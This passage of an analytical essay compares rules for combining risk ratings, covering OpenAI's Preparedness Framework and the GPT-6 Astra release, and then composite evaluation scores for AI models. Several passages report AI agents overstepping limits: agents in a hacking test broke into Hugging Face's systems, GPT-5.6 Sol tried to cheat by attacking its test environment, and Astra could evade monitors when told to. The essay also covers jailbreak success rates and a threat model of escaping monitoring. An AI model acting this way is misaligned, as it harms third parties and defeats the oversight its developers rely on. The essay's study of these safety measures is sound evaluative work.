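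The revision also lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards in one category if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The release began two days later.

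OpenAI also applies a weakest-link rule within the cybersecurity category, where a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some of those protections. It needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

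The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited the lack of such an attack to argue for a High rating, but it chose the stricter one.

In the biological and chemical category, Astra exceeded OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four tests for High and on none of the four for Critical. OpenAI rated Astra High as a precaution, although the company suspected that two of those three tests had become too easy to be informative. Astra did not reach High for self-improvement. Its results in the three categories are therefore Critical, High and below High.

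The version of Astra most people can use refuses many of the tasks that led to the Critical rating. Security professionals can apply for wider access through the Daybreak Blue programme, which OpenAI planned to open after a small group had tested the most advanced functions. With the standard safeguards, Astra completes 2.4% of tasks that involve building a demonstration attack, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue access.

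Other safeguards apply to everyone. Classifiers block dangerous answers, and a monitoring system reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these checks may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Would the 2023 rule have allowed the release?

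Under the 2023 framework, if Astra was rated Critical before safeguards, OpenAI would have had to use safeguards to lower its rating to High to continue developing it, and to Medium to deploy it. Restricting its advanced functions to trusted users is the kind of safeguard the framework mentioned.

OpenAI has not published an after-safeguards level for Astra, since the current framework does not use one. The fall from 92% to 2.4% on demonstration attacks suggests that an ordinary user gets far less than the model's full ability. But the 2023 tests were meant to find the worst known case, and a determined attacker would try to trick the model into cooperating. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used such tricks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model did not refuse the other 8.5%, though in normal use the classifiers might still stop them.

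According to the system card, any model of this kind probably has some jailbreaks that work across many forbidden requests, and OpenAI aims to make them take a lot of time and effort to find. If the worst case includes an attacker who succeeds after weeks of effort, Astra might still be high or critical risk after safeguards, and the old rule would have blocked its release. If the risk level reflects what attackers can realistically obtain, a medium rating is defensible. The 2023 framework did not specify how much effort to assume, so it is unclear whether the old rule would have permitted the release, but OpenAI would have had to choose a risk level and defend it.

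The 2023 framework also required dependable evidence that a critical model would not start critical-level tasks without explicit instructions. OpenAI tested this by giving models extremely hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none. That is encouraging, but six days after the release OpenAI added a note to the card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. OpenAI also reports in the card that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to.

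Whether OpenAI followed its 2025 rule is also debatable. In August, it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls but let other work continue. OpenAI can reply that it did not formally rate Astra Critical until 1 September, when it also described the safeguards such a model needs. But it described them in a blog post, whereas in 2025 it had expected to update the framework itself before any model reached Critical.

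### The Hugging Face incident and the planned rewrite

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. After retrospective tests, OpenAI believed that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack, but the agents were running in a research environment.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it had not monitored every training and testing run in which models used tools. It paused some training for two weeks, required monitoring for more of these runs, and isolated risky work more strictly from the internet. Combining ratings differently would not have closed these gaps, because the harm occurred before OpenAI had a release decision to make.

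In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as already under way. The Astra system card, which OpenAI last amended on 29 September, still applies the April 2025 thresholds. OpenAI (2026) had also published a Frontier Governance Framework in May, which explains how the company's practices meet new laws in California and the European Union but leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

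### The case for separate thresholds

Separate thresholds let OpenAI match its safeguards to each danger. A model that refuses questions about viruses could still break out of a test environment, so that danger needs a different safeguard, such as isolating the environment. Engineers could not tell from an overall score of "Critical" which safeguard to work on. Astra would also get the same score as a model that was Critical in all three categories.

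In 2023, OpenAI wrote that separate categories would allow more specific safeguards and reduce the need for "broader, more disruptive actions". The highest-level rule still allowed such safeguards because the scorecard listed every category. The 2025 revision added a list of the safeguards each threshold requires.

Those requirements are loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the standard for safeguards at High "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI's process does require a way to measure each safeguard and a target for it to meet. For Astra, however, OpenAI released only a summary of the Safeguards Report to the public, because it considers some of the details useful to attackers. Outsiders can therefore check only part of the reasoning behind the company's judgment that the safeguards were sufficient.

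### What separate thresholds can miss

Without an overall score, no single rating describes the whole model, but someone still has to approve or reject the release. The Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that remains after safeguards and makes one recommendation. The old overall score added no information to the category ratings, because it only repeated the worst one.

A more serious concern is that OpenAI can remove a category. GPT-4o scored above low only in persuasion, so without that category its overall rating would have been low. As with the insurers' crash tests, even a strict rule misses a danger that nobody rates. Removing a category can never make a highest-level rule or a set of separate thresholds stricter.

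OpenAI said it removed persuasion because many of its dangers need society-wide solutions and do not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The company still forbids using its products for political campaigning and investigates influence operations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument for the removal "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that persuasion often needs a response from society but denied that this excused OpenAI. He pointed to the company's own 2023 definition of critical persuasion, the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

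Mowshowitz is more convincing than OpenAI on extreme persuasion. In 2023 OpenAI described a model capable of it as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, which is hard to reconcile with the view that persuasion risks do not meet its definition of severe harm. The company's position is more reasonable for ordinary propaganda, whose effects are gradual and hard to measure. It could have kept persuasion as a research category, as it did with nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz reports that he asked OpenAI's o3 model about the change and that it recommended doing at least that much.

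Dangers can also combine across categories. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its categories were likely to interact and that it had grouped risks partly for convenience. For example, a model that is fairly good at finding security flaws and at working alone for days might be able to carry out an attack that neither ability would allow by itself, yet it could be below High in both. Separate thresholds would then require no safeguards, and the old rule would have rated the model medium and allowed its release. Restoring the overall score would not help, because the maximum doesn't account for combinations either.

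The 2025 framework covers some combinations of abilities directly. According to the framework, a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might escape the systems that monitor it, which would undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. If a model has long-range autonomy and reaches High in any tracked category, the framework requires an additional report on whether the model might cause harm by itself. These provisions cover only the combinations OpenAI has thought of, and only once one of the abilities has reached High.

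### Thresholds at other developers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also ties safeguards to capability thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its separate reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Both companies therefore assess a model's capabilities separately from the adequacy of its safeguards. OpenAI's 2023 scorecard had combined the two into a single risk level that already accounted for safeguards.

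Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, and in April 2026 the company added tracked capability levels in some areas. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes a holistic assessment of a model's capabilities that ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. This lets reviewers consider combinations that the separate levels miss, but the result depends on their judgement, much as a bank's composite rating depends on its examiner's.

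## Evaluation scores for AI models

OpenAI stopped combining its risk ratings in 2025, but researchers still design composite scores for AI models, and some give deployment advice based on the scores. The component scores usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

### An average with a deployment threshold

Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, propose a Composite Reliability Score for models that answer questions. It has three components, each from 0 to 1:

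- calibration: 1 − (the model's calibration error ÷ the largest error in the comparison), where calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy
- robustness: the share of its accuracy that the model keeps when testers add typing errors, paraphrase the questions or replace key words
- uncertainty: how well the model's doubts separate its wrong answers from its right ones, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation

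The score is the equally weighted mean. Salla and colleagues consider a model that scores 0.8 or more "suitable for deployment with minimal supervision". They judge that a model scoring from 0.6 to 0.8 needs human oversight, and that one scoring below 0.6 is unsuitable for safety-critical work.

Components of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4 average 0.8, which still qualifies a model for minimal supervision. If the 0.4 is for robustness, the model loses 60% of its accuracy when the wording of questions changes. A model that answers 80% of clean questions correctly would answer 32% of the altered ones correctly.

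Of the ten models tested, only Mistral-8x22B reached the top tier, with component scores of 0.91, 0.78 and 0.73. A weakest-link rule would give it a score of 0.73 and leave the top tier empty. The rule would also move DeepSeek R1 from third place to joint sixth, and Kimi K2 from seventh to fourth.

Salla and colleagues tried two other sets of weights and report that the top and bottom of the ranking stayed the same. This result provides little evidence about compensation. Mistral-8x22B has the best score on every component and Falcon-7B the worst, so no positive weights could change their positions.

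The bigger problem is that the 0.8 threshold is fixed, while the calibration component depends on which other models are in the comparison. Mistral-8x22B has an average calibration error of 0.031 and the worst model has 0.062, so the stated formula gives Mistral-8x22B a calibration score of 0.50, not the 0.91 in the results table. Its composite would then be 0.67. If the researchers added one poorly calibrated model with an error of 0.29, Mistral-8x22B's composite would rise to 0.80, placing it in the top tier.

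The composites of the three lowest models don't match their components either. Falcon-7B's component scores are 0, 0.51 and 0.41, which average 0.31, but the table lists 0.52. Mistral-7B's components average 0.58, below the cutoff for use with human oversight, but its listed score of 0.63 is above it.

### A weighted average with a policy gate

*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) describes software that tests an application before each release. The applications either sort support tickets or answer questions from retrieved documents. The readiness score is a weighted average of up to six components: task success, policy compliance, faithfulness to the source documents, retrieval of the right documents, cost and speed. The software has three sets of weights, for users who care most about cost, risk or speed.

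Policy compliance also acts as a gate, so a version that violates policy fails however high its average is. The gate is necessary because the average can stay high despite violations. When the application sorts tickets, the retrieval component does not apply, which leaves a total weight of 0.90 under the speed-first setting, and policy has 0.15 of that. An application that broke the policy every time and was otherwise perfect would score 0.83. Even the risk-first weights would give it 0.71.

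Maiorano tested the gate by removing safety instructions from a prompt. On 60 customer-support tickets, policy compliance fell from 97% to zero, while the share of tickets sent to the right department rose from 28% to 35%. The gate blocked that version. It also blocked a version tested on IT tickets, where compliance fell from 93.3% to 91.5% and task success fell slightly. With about 60 tickets, that drop in compliance amounts to one extra violation, which could easily be chance.

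When a component is missing, the software drops it and divides by the remaining weights:

score = sum of (weight × component) ÷ sum of weights, over the measured components only

Dropping a component has the same effect as assuming it would have scored the average of the others. A missing component therefore improves an application's score if its true result would have been worse than that average. Maiorano limits this danger by listing missing components next to the score.

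Neither policy nor task success applies to the document questions, so the readiness score for them is an average with no gate. On questions about finance, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.39 for faithfulness but 0.71 for readiness under the speed-first weights. Cost and speed account for about three-quarters of the 0.71. Maiorano suspects that the faithfulness test penalises GPT-5.2 for paraphrasing, so the 0.39 may be too low. A user who trusts the test would still want to set a minimum faithfulness score, because the policy gate doesn't apply to this kind of application.

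### A geometric mean scaled to the models tested

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, tested twelve models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. An appendix combines four components with a geometric mean:

- how often harmful requests succeed inside a jailbreak
- how often the model's reply is neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance
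- how much the jailbreak raises the success rate above that of the plain request
- the gap between the success rates for cybercrime and for requests related to weapons of mass destruction

Min–max scaling gives the worst of the twelve models a 0 on each component, so under a geometric mean, a model that is last on any component gets an overall score of 0. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, scores 0 for this reason. If Pal had left it out, Llama-3.2-1B would have been last on the first three components, and its overall score would have fallen from about 20 to 0 without any change in the model itself.

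The third component is the first, the success rate under attack, minus the success rate of plain requests. The first and third components have a correlation of 0.996 across the twelve models, so success under attack is nearly counted twice. The subtraction can also reward bad behaviour. If a model began to comply with more plain harmful requests while attacks succeeded as often as before, the jailbreak would appear to add less, and the composite would improve.

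Pal acknowledges the double counting and uses the score only to describe the models' profiles. The score would be a poor basis for a deployment decision, because a cutoff of 50 would mean something different each time the list of models changed.

### The Systemic Risk Index

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate and reduce that risk, but does not specify which tests provide useful evidence. The accompanying code of practice names four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) grouped 19 public benchmarks under these headings and ran 1,188 items from them on 18 models. Their website, the Systemic Risk Index, gives scores from 0 to 100, where higher means safer, and lets readers switch between an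 average and a "worst case".

The researchers first give the model each item as published, but don't score the result because the model may have seen the item in training. They then change the request in four ways: they paraphrase it, switch it between formal and casual language, reframe it (for example as "How would one do this?") and ask the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, they place the request in an invented workplace, with instructions, documents and some pressure to comply.

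Write s(i, j) for the score on item i in version j. With N items, the worst-case option is

worst case = (1/N) × sum over all items i of [the lowest s(i, j) across the versions j]

The worst-case option is a mixed rule that takes the minimum within each item and the average across items. Suppose testers give two models the same ten requests, each in five versions. The first model gives in to one version of every request, and the second gives in to all five versions of two requests. Both resist 80% of the time, so each has an average score of 80. The worst-case option gives the first model 0 and the second 80.

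The worst-case score is a sensible way to account for an attacker who can keep rephrasing a request until something works. Emmerson and colleagues test all the versions on the same requests, so their results also show exactly how far the failures coincide. When each item is scored pass or fail, the worst-case score is the share of requests on which the model passes every version.

### How the choice changes grades and rankings

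The index also publishes letter grades, which closely fit fifteen equal bands from F− to A+. The next table applies those bands to both options for six of the models.

| Model | Average | Worst case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 (A) | 73.2 (B) | −16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 (A−) | 65.4 (B−) | −18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 (B) | 35.8 (D+) | −36.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 (B) | 50.3 (C) | −22.1 |
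| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.3 (B−) | 30.8 (D) | −29.5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 (C−) | 16.2 (F+) | −28.6 |

Every model scores between 14 and 37 points lower on the worst case than on the average, but the order hardly changes. Nine of the 18 models change places, eight of them by one place, and the rank correlation between the two lists is 0.99. Llama 3.1 8B moves furthest, from 11th to 13th. The choice of score therefore matters much more to someone with a fixed cutoff than to someone who wants the safest model on the list. With a cutoff of 60, 16 models would pass on the average and seven on the worst case.

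Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B are the most instructive pair because their averages are almost equal. Llama scores about the same on the reworded requests (72.6) and in the workplace scenarios (72.3), and neither score reflects its worst-case score, which is only half as high. The worst-case score is so low because Llama fails on different requests in different versions, whereas Gemma more often fails on the same ones.

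### What the worst-case option still averages

The index takes the minimum only at the level of single items. It then averages items into benchmarks, benchmarks into risk categories, and the four categories into one grade. Developers' totals in the published table are close to their models' worst-case results. Anthropic scores 85.7 for CBRN, 73.3 for cyber offence, 75.4 for loss of control and 59.8 for manipulation. Its overall score is the mean of these four, 73.5, which is a B+.

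A weakest-link rule across categories would give Anthropic 59.8, or C+. All nine developers would get a lower grade, and two pairs would swap places:

| Developer | Mean of the four categories | Lowest category |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 59.6 (C+) | 41.4 (C−) |
| Z.ai | 59.3 (C+) | 48.1 (C) |
| Google | 50.9 (C) | 37.4 (D+) |
| Alibaba | 48.3 (C) | 39.1 (D+) |

Eclipsing also happens inside a category. Google's models score 97.2 on HarmBench, a set of direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm, but 24.6 on SOSBench, whose requests are specific enough for a good answer to be of practical use. The average is 60.9, so Google gets a B− for CBRN despite a D− on what is arguably the more worrying test. A reader who has selected "worst case" might reasonably expect that D− to count for more. Readers can see the D− on the website by expanding the row.

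The averages also give some benchmarks far more weight than others. The loss-of-control category has only one benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions about whether the model wants things like power or survival. That benchmark determines a quarter of the overall score. The manipulation category also counts for a quarter but has eleven benchmarks, so each has one-eleventh as much influence as the loss-of-control benchmark.

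The lowest category should not necessarily set the grade. Manipulation is the lowest category for seven of the nine developers. Its benchmarks include tests of how a model rates political leaders and whether it notices that a famous quotation is misattributed. A 40 on such tests is surely less alarming than a 40 for weapons. Nobody has drawn curves like those in Smith's water index to put these four risks on one scale of harm.

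The comparison is fairer within an item, because all versions are supposed to make the same request. Emmerson and colleagues had one person check 96 of the altered requests against the originals, and 83% still tested the same harm. For manipulation, only half of the paraphrases and changes of tone did. The check covered three kinds of alteration, so if faults occur independently, about 42% of items have at least one faulty version among those three. A faulty version won't always get a low score, but when it does, that score sets the item's result under the worst-case option, while averaging reduces its effect.

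### Adjusting the score for capability

The website has a slider that brings in how capable a model is, on the grounds that a weak model can do less damage. If s is the safety score, c is capability on a scale from 0 to 100, and w is the setting of the slider, then

adjusted score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

The score is a weighted geometric mean of safe behaviour and incapability. The user sets the weight w with a slider that runs from 0, where only behaviour counts, to 1, where only incapability counts. Moving the slider can change ratings and rankings a lot.

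The idea is reasonable, but the formula penalizes well-behaved models for being capable. At w = 0.5, a model that resists every harmful request (s = 100) and has a capability of 60 gets the same score, √4,000 or about 63, as a model that does badly (s = 50) and has a capability of 20. If capability determines how much damage a harmful answer can do, a model that never gives one should get a perfect score, whatever its capability. The formula would make more sense as an allowance for weaknesses that the tests missed, which matter more in a capable model.

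Emmerson and colleagues offer the index as a way to inspect evidence and do not certify any model as safe, though readers may not take it that way. Of the 21 users the researchers surveyed, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not.

### Confidence intervals for compliance scores

All these scores are estimates from a limited number of test cases, so a model that scores 0.81 against a cutoff of 0.80 may have passed by chance. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) therefore replaces the usual pass or fail with three outcomes. A system passes if its whole 95% confidence interval is above the cutoff and fails if the whole interval is below. Otherwise the result is undecided. In one simulation, two successive checks on an AI agent had a combined score of 0.808, with an interval from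 0.768 to 0.847. The agent would pass at a cutoff of 0.75, but the result would be undecided at 0.80.

Their compliance score combines accuracy, explainability and robustness. All three come from the same test cases, so one unlucky sample can distort them together. For the mean of three components with equal standard errors σ and a correlation of r between their errors,

variance of the mean = (3σ² + 6rσ²) ÷ 9 = (σ²/3) × (1 + 2r)

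The correct interval is thus √(1 + 2r) times as wide as one that assumes independent errors, or 26% wider at r = 0.3. In simulations, 95% intervals that ignored the correlations contained the true score 80.2% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the scenario, while intervals that allowed for them contained it 94.1% to 97.1% of the time. The effect was small on a real set of German loan applications, where ignoring the correlations changed the width of the interval for the full compliance score by at most about 3%.

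A minimum is simpler as long as one component is clearly the lowest. Small errors in the others don't change the result, so the composite has the same interval as the lowest component, and correlations between components don't affect it.

When two components of a weakest-link score nearly tie, which one is lowest depends on the sample. The standard formula for the confidence interval uses the slope of the composite with respect to each component, but at a tie there is no single slope, because a tiny change can switch which component determines the composite. The usual alternative is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test cases and recalculates the score each time, but it can also fail at a tie.

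Sokolov and colleagues produced a near-tie by disturbing the loan data until robustness fell to the level of accuracy. The bootstrap interval was 27% narrower than the formula's for one model and 23% narrower for the other. They take this as a sign of instability, since neither method is guaranteed to be valid near a tie. Some narrowing is expected, because the smaller of two independent and equally noisy estimates varies about 17% less than either estimate alone. But the smaller estimate also tends to be too low, so a narrow interval around it can still miss the true value.

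Near a tie, they advise looking at the components' own intervals or using a method designed for such cases. An easy way to apply the first option to a deployment decision is to deploy only if the 95% lower bound of every component reaches the cutoff. If some component is really below the cutoff, the system can pass only if that component's bound is wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time. That limit holds even though, as with Lonkar's gates, the bounds may not all be correct at once. The drawback is that a good system with many components just above the cutoff will often fail.

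The correlations are between measurement errors, so they do not show how often the components fail together in use. The combined score of 0.808 is the product of the two checks' scores, 0.937 and 0.862. Each score is a geometric mean of accuracy, explainability and robustness, not a probability, so the product is not the chance that both checks work. Even if the scores were probabilities, the product would equal that chance only if the checks failed independently.

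### Is the minimum conservative?

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, make the most general case for weakest-link scoring of AI models. Their example is a model with 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factuality, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence. The mean is 0.79, which could be used to justify deploying a model that is often wrong. They call this "trust inflation". They propose the minimum, 0.41, as the default for safety-critical evaluation whenever the components are serially dependent, meaning that failure in one undermines the others, as a factual error undermines an otherwise coherent answer.

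They correctly state that the reliability of such a chain can't exceed that of its lowest component. But they also call the minimum the "conservative endpoint" of the possible rules, when for a chain it is the best case. If the four scores are probabilities and a good answer needs all four components to succeed, the chance of a good answer is between 0.16 and 0.41 (the lowest score), and it is 0.32 if failures are independent.

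The label fits the ordered weighted averages, the family of rules that Gilda and Gilda have in mind. These rules sort the scores from best to worst and assign a weight to each position. Putting all the weight on the last position gives the minimum, putting it all on the first gives the maximum, and equal weights give the mean. No rule in the family can produce a result below the lowest score.

They also offer an algebraic argument based on t-norms, which are rules for combining degrees of truth with "and". The order of the inputs makes no difference to a t-norm, raising an input never lowers the result, and combining any score with 1 leaves it unchanged. Gilda and Gilda point out that the minimum is the only continuous t-norm for which combining a score with itself changes nothing, and conclude that it must be the conservative endpoint for serial components. But for any t-norm T,

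T(a, b) ≤ T(a, 1) = a, and likewise T(a, b) ≤ b

so no t-norm ever exceeds the minimum. The product is a t-norm too, and so is the lower bound for a chain of two, max(0, a + b − 1). Among t-norms the minimum is the most lenient. The property they single out suits one piece of evidence that somebody has counted twice. Two steps that can each fail separately are a different matter, and the second step should lower the result.

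Gilda and Gilda cite as evidence a 2024 benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues for programs that check reasoning. They say it demonstrates that the least confident step in a model's reasoning predicts failure better than any average of the steps. In their reference list, they instead say it shows that a chain of reasoning is as reliable as its weakest step. The first claim could be true without the second, because a good predictor only has to put chains in roughly the right order, while a deployment cutoff requires knowing the actual level of risk.

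Ranking chains by their weakest step may not even put them in order of overall reliability. A chain of three steps that each succeed 90% of the time has a higher minimum than a chain with steps at 80%, 99% and 99%. But if failures are independent, the first chain works 73% of the time and the second 78%.

Gilda and Gilda treat components as parallel when their failures are independent, and give a model's performance in English and Spanish as an example. They recommend combining parallel components with a "probabilistic combination" that gives credit for redundant evidence. But components can fail independently without being backups for each other. The usual formula for redundant parts would combine scores of 0.9 in English and 0.5 in Spanish into 1 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95, even though someone who speaks only Spanish would still be using a model that scores 0.5 in that language.

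They make the opposite mistake when they rate evidence. They cap the reliability of each kind of test, at 0.70 for a test graded by another AI model and 0.95 for a controlled human study, and apply the lowest cap to the whole set. A developer with a good human study would then lower the reliability cap from 0.95 to 0.70 by adding an AI-graded test, even if both tests measured the same thing and agreed. If either test would be sufficient evidence by itself, the stronger one should set the starting point, as with a guaranteed debt.

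Their main demand is easier to accept, because it is only that evaluators choose the rule openly and state it. They don't claim that the minimum is always right. To describe the rule, they suggest a single number, a "pessimism parameter" that is 0 for the maximum, 0.5 for the mean and 1 for the minimum. But different rules can have the same parameter. In their own example, the mean gives 0.79, putting half the weight on the best score and half on the worst gives 0.68, and splitting the weight between the two middle scores gives 0.90. All three rules have a parameter of 0.5, so an evaluator would have to publish the weights to identify the rule.

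Gilda and Gilda also applied both rules to HELM, a set of public leaderboards from Stanford. On one leaderboard, with 54 models and ten tests, the top five models by mean and the top five by minimum didn't overlap, and one model moved 21 places between the two rankings. They conclude that ranking by minimum favors models that don't do very badly on the hardest tests.

Much of this has a simpler explanation. Translation typically has the lowest score on that leaderboard, at about 0.26. The translation test uses BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference version, and a good translation can share few of them. The other tests include multiple-choice exams, where 0.26 would be close to the score from guessing. If translation is nearly always the lowest score, the minimum ranks the models by translation alone, and the other nine tests don't affect the ranking.

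## How the rules compare on noise, incentives and gaming

Organisations have adopted, defended and abandoned both kinds of rule. The table takes one rule from each of the seven cases.

| Case | Rule | Stated reason | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water quality (Smith's index) | Lowest suitability score | Weights are arbitrary and contentious | None; NIWA knew of nobody who had applied the index |
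| Failure analysis | Severity × occurrence × detection | Teams need an order to work in | A table with three grades replaced it in 2019, because very different failures could get the same number |
| Car safety (Euro NCAP) | Weighted average with a floor in each area | A car with one poor area does not give good all-round protection | By 2016 the floors alone set the stars |
| Credit ratings (S&P, projects) | Lower of the construction and operation assessments | The assessment covers the project's full life | S&P kept the rule in its 2022 criteria |
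| Bank supervision (Federal Reserve) | One deficient grade costs a firm its "well managed" status | A firm is sound only if its capital, liquidity and governance all are | Since January 2026 a firm may have one Deficient-1 grade |
| OpenAI's scorecard | Highest of four risk levels | Waiting for every category to worsen would be unsafe | Separate thresholds replaced the overall score in 2025 |
| AI evaluation (Composite Reliability Score) | Equally weighted average | Salla and colleagues assume that the three components contribute equally to reliability | None so far |

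Rules have changed in different directions. Euro NCAP dropped the average and kept the floors, while the Federal Reserve Board voted six to one to loosen a weakest-link rule. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), Randal Quarles, a former vice chair of the Board, called the old rule the "ascetic principle".

Most of the stated reasons concern what a good score should mean, with little about errors in the ratings or what companies do once they know the rule.

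### Noise and false alarms

An average responds to every component in proportion to its weight, while a minimum responds only to the worst one. Averaging also partly cancels independent errors. Suppose a system deserves 80 on each of five equally weighted components, and each rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average then has an expected value of 80 and a standard deviation of 5 ÷ √5, or about 2.2 points.

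The minimum of the same five ratings is usually too low, because it picks out the component with the unluckiest error. If the errors are standard normal, the lowest of n errors is above x only when all n of them are, so

P(lowest error > x) = (1 − Φ(x))ⁿ

where Φ(x) is the chance that a single error is below x. From this formula, the expected lowest error is −1.16 standard deviations for five components and −1.54 for ten. The system that deserves 80 throughout can therefore expect a minimum of about 74 with five components and 72 with ten. Its chance of reaching a cutoff of 75 is 0.841⁵, or 42%, with five components, and only 18% with ten. The average of the five would reach 75 about 99% of the time.

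The bias almost disappears when one component is far below the others, because random error then seldom affects which one is lowest. This can reverse a ranking. A second system with true scores of 75 on one component and 95 on the other four has an expected minimum of almost exactly 75, slightly above the first system's 74, even though its weakest component is worse than any of the first system's. If the evaluator tests every component four times and averages the results, the errors halve, the first system's expected minimum rises to about 77, and it correctly ranks above the second.

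Noise affects gates too. Suppose each of ten gates wrongly fails a sound system 5% of the time, and the errors are independent. The system passes all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the gates wrongly block it about 40% of the time.

In practice, errors are often correlated, such as when one strict judge grades every component. A shared error shifts all the ratings equally, so only the separate errors make one component look worse than the rest. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the minimum's expected shortfall shrinks to √(1 − r) times its value for independent errors, while the standard deviation of an average of n components grows to √((1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n) times that of one component. The table gives the shortfalls and the standard deviation in multiples of one component's standard deviation.

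| Correlation | Shortfall of the minimum, five components | Shortfall of the minimum, ten components | Standard deviation of the average, five components | Chance that ten 5% gates block a sound system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 0.45 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.09 | 0.77 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5% |

Correlated errors reduce the bias of a minimum, but they also make an average less precise. An evaluator who uses one judge to score every component therefore loses much of the benefit of averaging.

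Loosening the gates reduces false alarms but lets more weak components through. Keeping the total false-alarm rate at 5% with ten independent gates requires a rate of only about 0.5% at each gate. If a component is two standard deviations below the sound level, a gate with a 5% false-alarm rate catches it 64% of the time, compared with about 28% for a gate with a 0.5% rate. More test cases would improve both detection rates, but they cost money.

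A developer can also aim higher than the cutoff. *READY or Not* (2026) evaluates policies that decide which of an AI agent's results go to a human reviewer. A policy qualifies only if the 95% lower bound on its reliability reaches a target on data the developer did not use to design it. The policy for one model, GLM-5.2, failed with an estimated reliability of 0.762 against a target of 0.76. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies designed with a safety margin qualified, compared with 46% of those designed without one.

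### Duplicated and faulty components

A designer can change an average score by listing the same component twice. A system with four components at 90 and one at 50 averages 82. Listing the 50 twice lowers the average to 76.7, and listing one of the 90s twice raises it to 83.3. The minimum is 50 in all three cases.

Duplicating a measure leaves the minimum unchanged only if both copies have the same score. If the evaluator measures the same property twice with independent errors, the lower result is on average 0.56 standard deviations too low. If two such measurements are used as gates, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, they wrongly block almost 10% of the systems that should pass.

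An equally weighted average can still count the same property more than once. *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (2026) uses the plain average of eight measures to rank programs that classify images of cervical cells. It weights the measures equally to avoid favouring accuracy over reliability or introducing subjective preferences. But the choice of measures still introduces a preference. Three measures concern correct classification and get 37.5% of the weight, while the five that concern calibration, uncertainty or losses on probability forecasts get 62.5%. Two of those five are variants of the same calibration error.

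A component that measures the wrong thing does more damage to a composite score than a duplicate one. *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (2026) describes a weighted score for answers from AI models run on a network of independent computers. On question answering, the score's agreement component had a correlation of −0.55 with the true quality of the answers, so it tended to favour worse ones. Removing that component and another for alignment raised the composite's correlation with true quality from 0.74 to 0.89. On summaries, where agreement had a weak positive correlation with quality, removing them made almost no difference.

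Taking the minimum would not have helped, because a component that gives good answers low scores will often have the lowest score and so determine the whole result.

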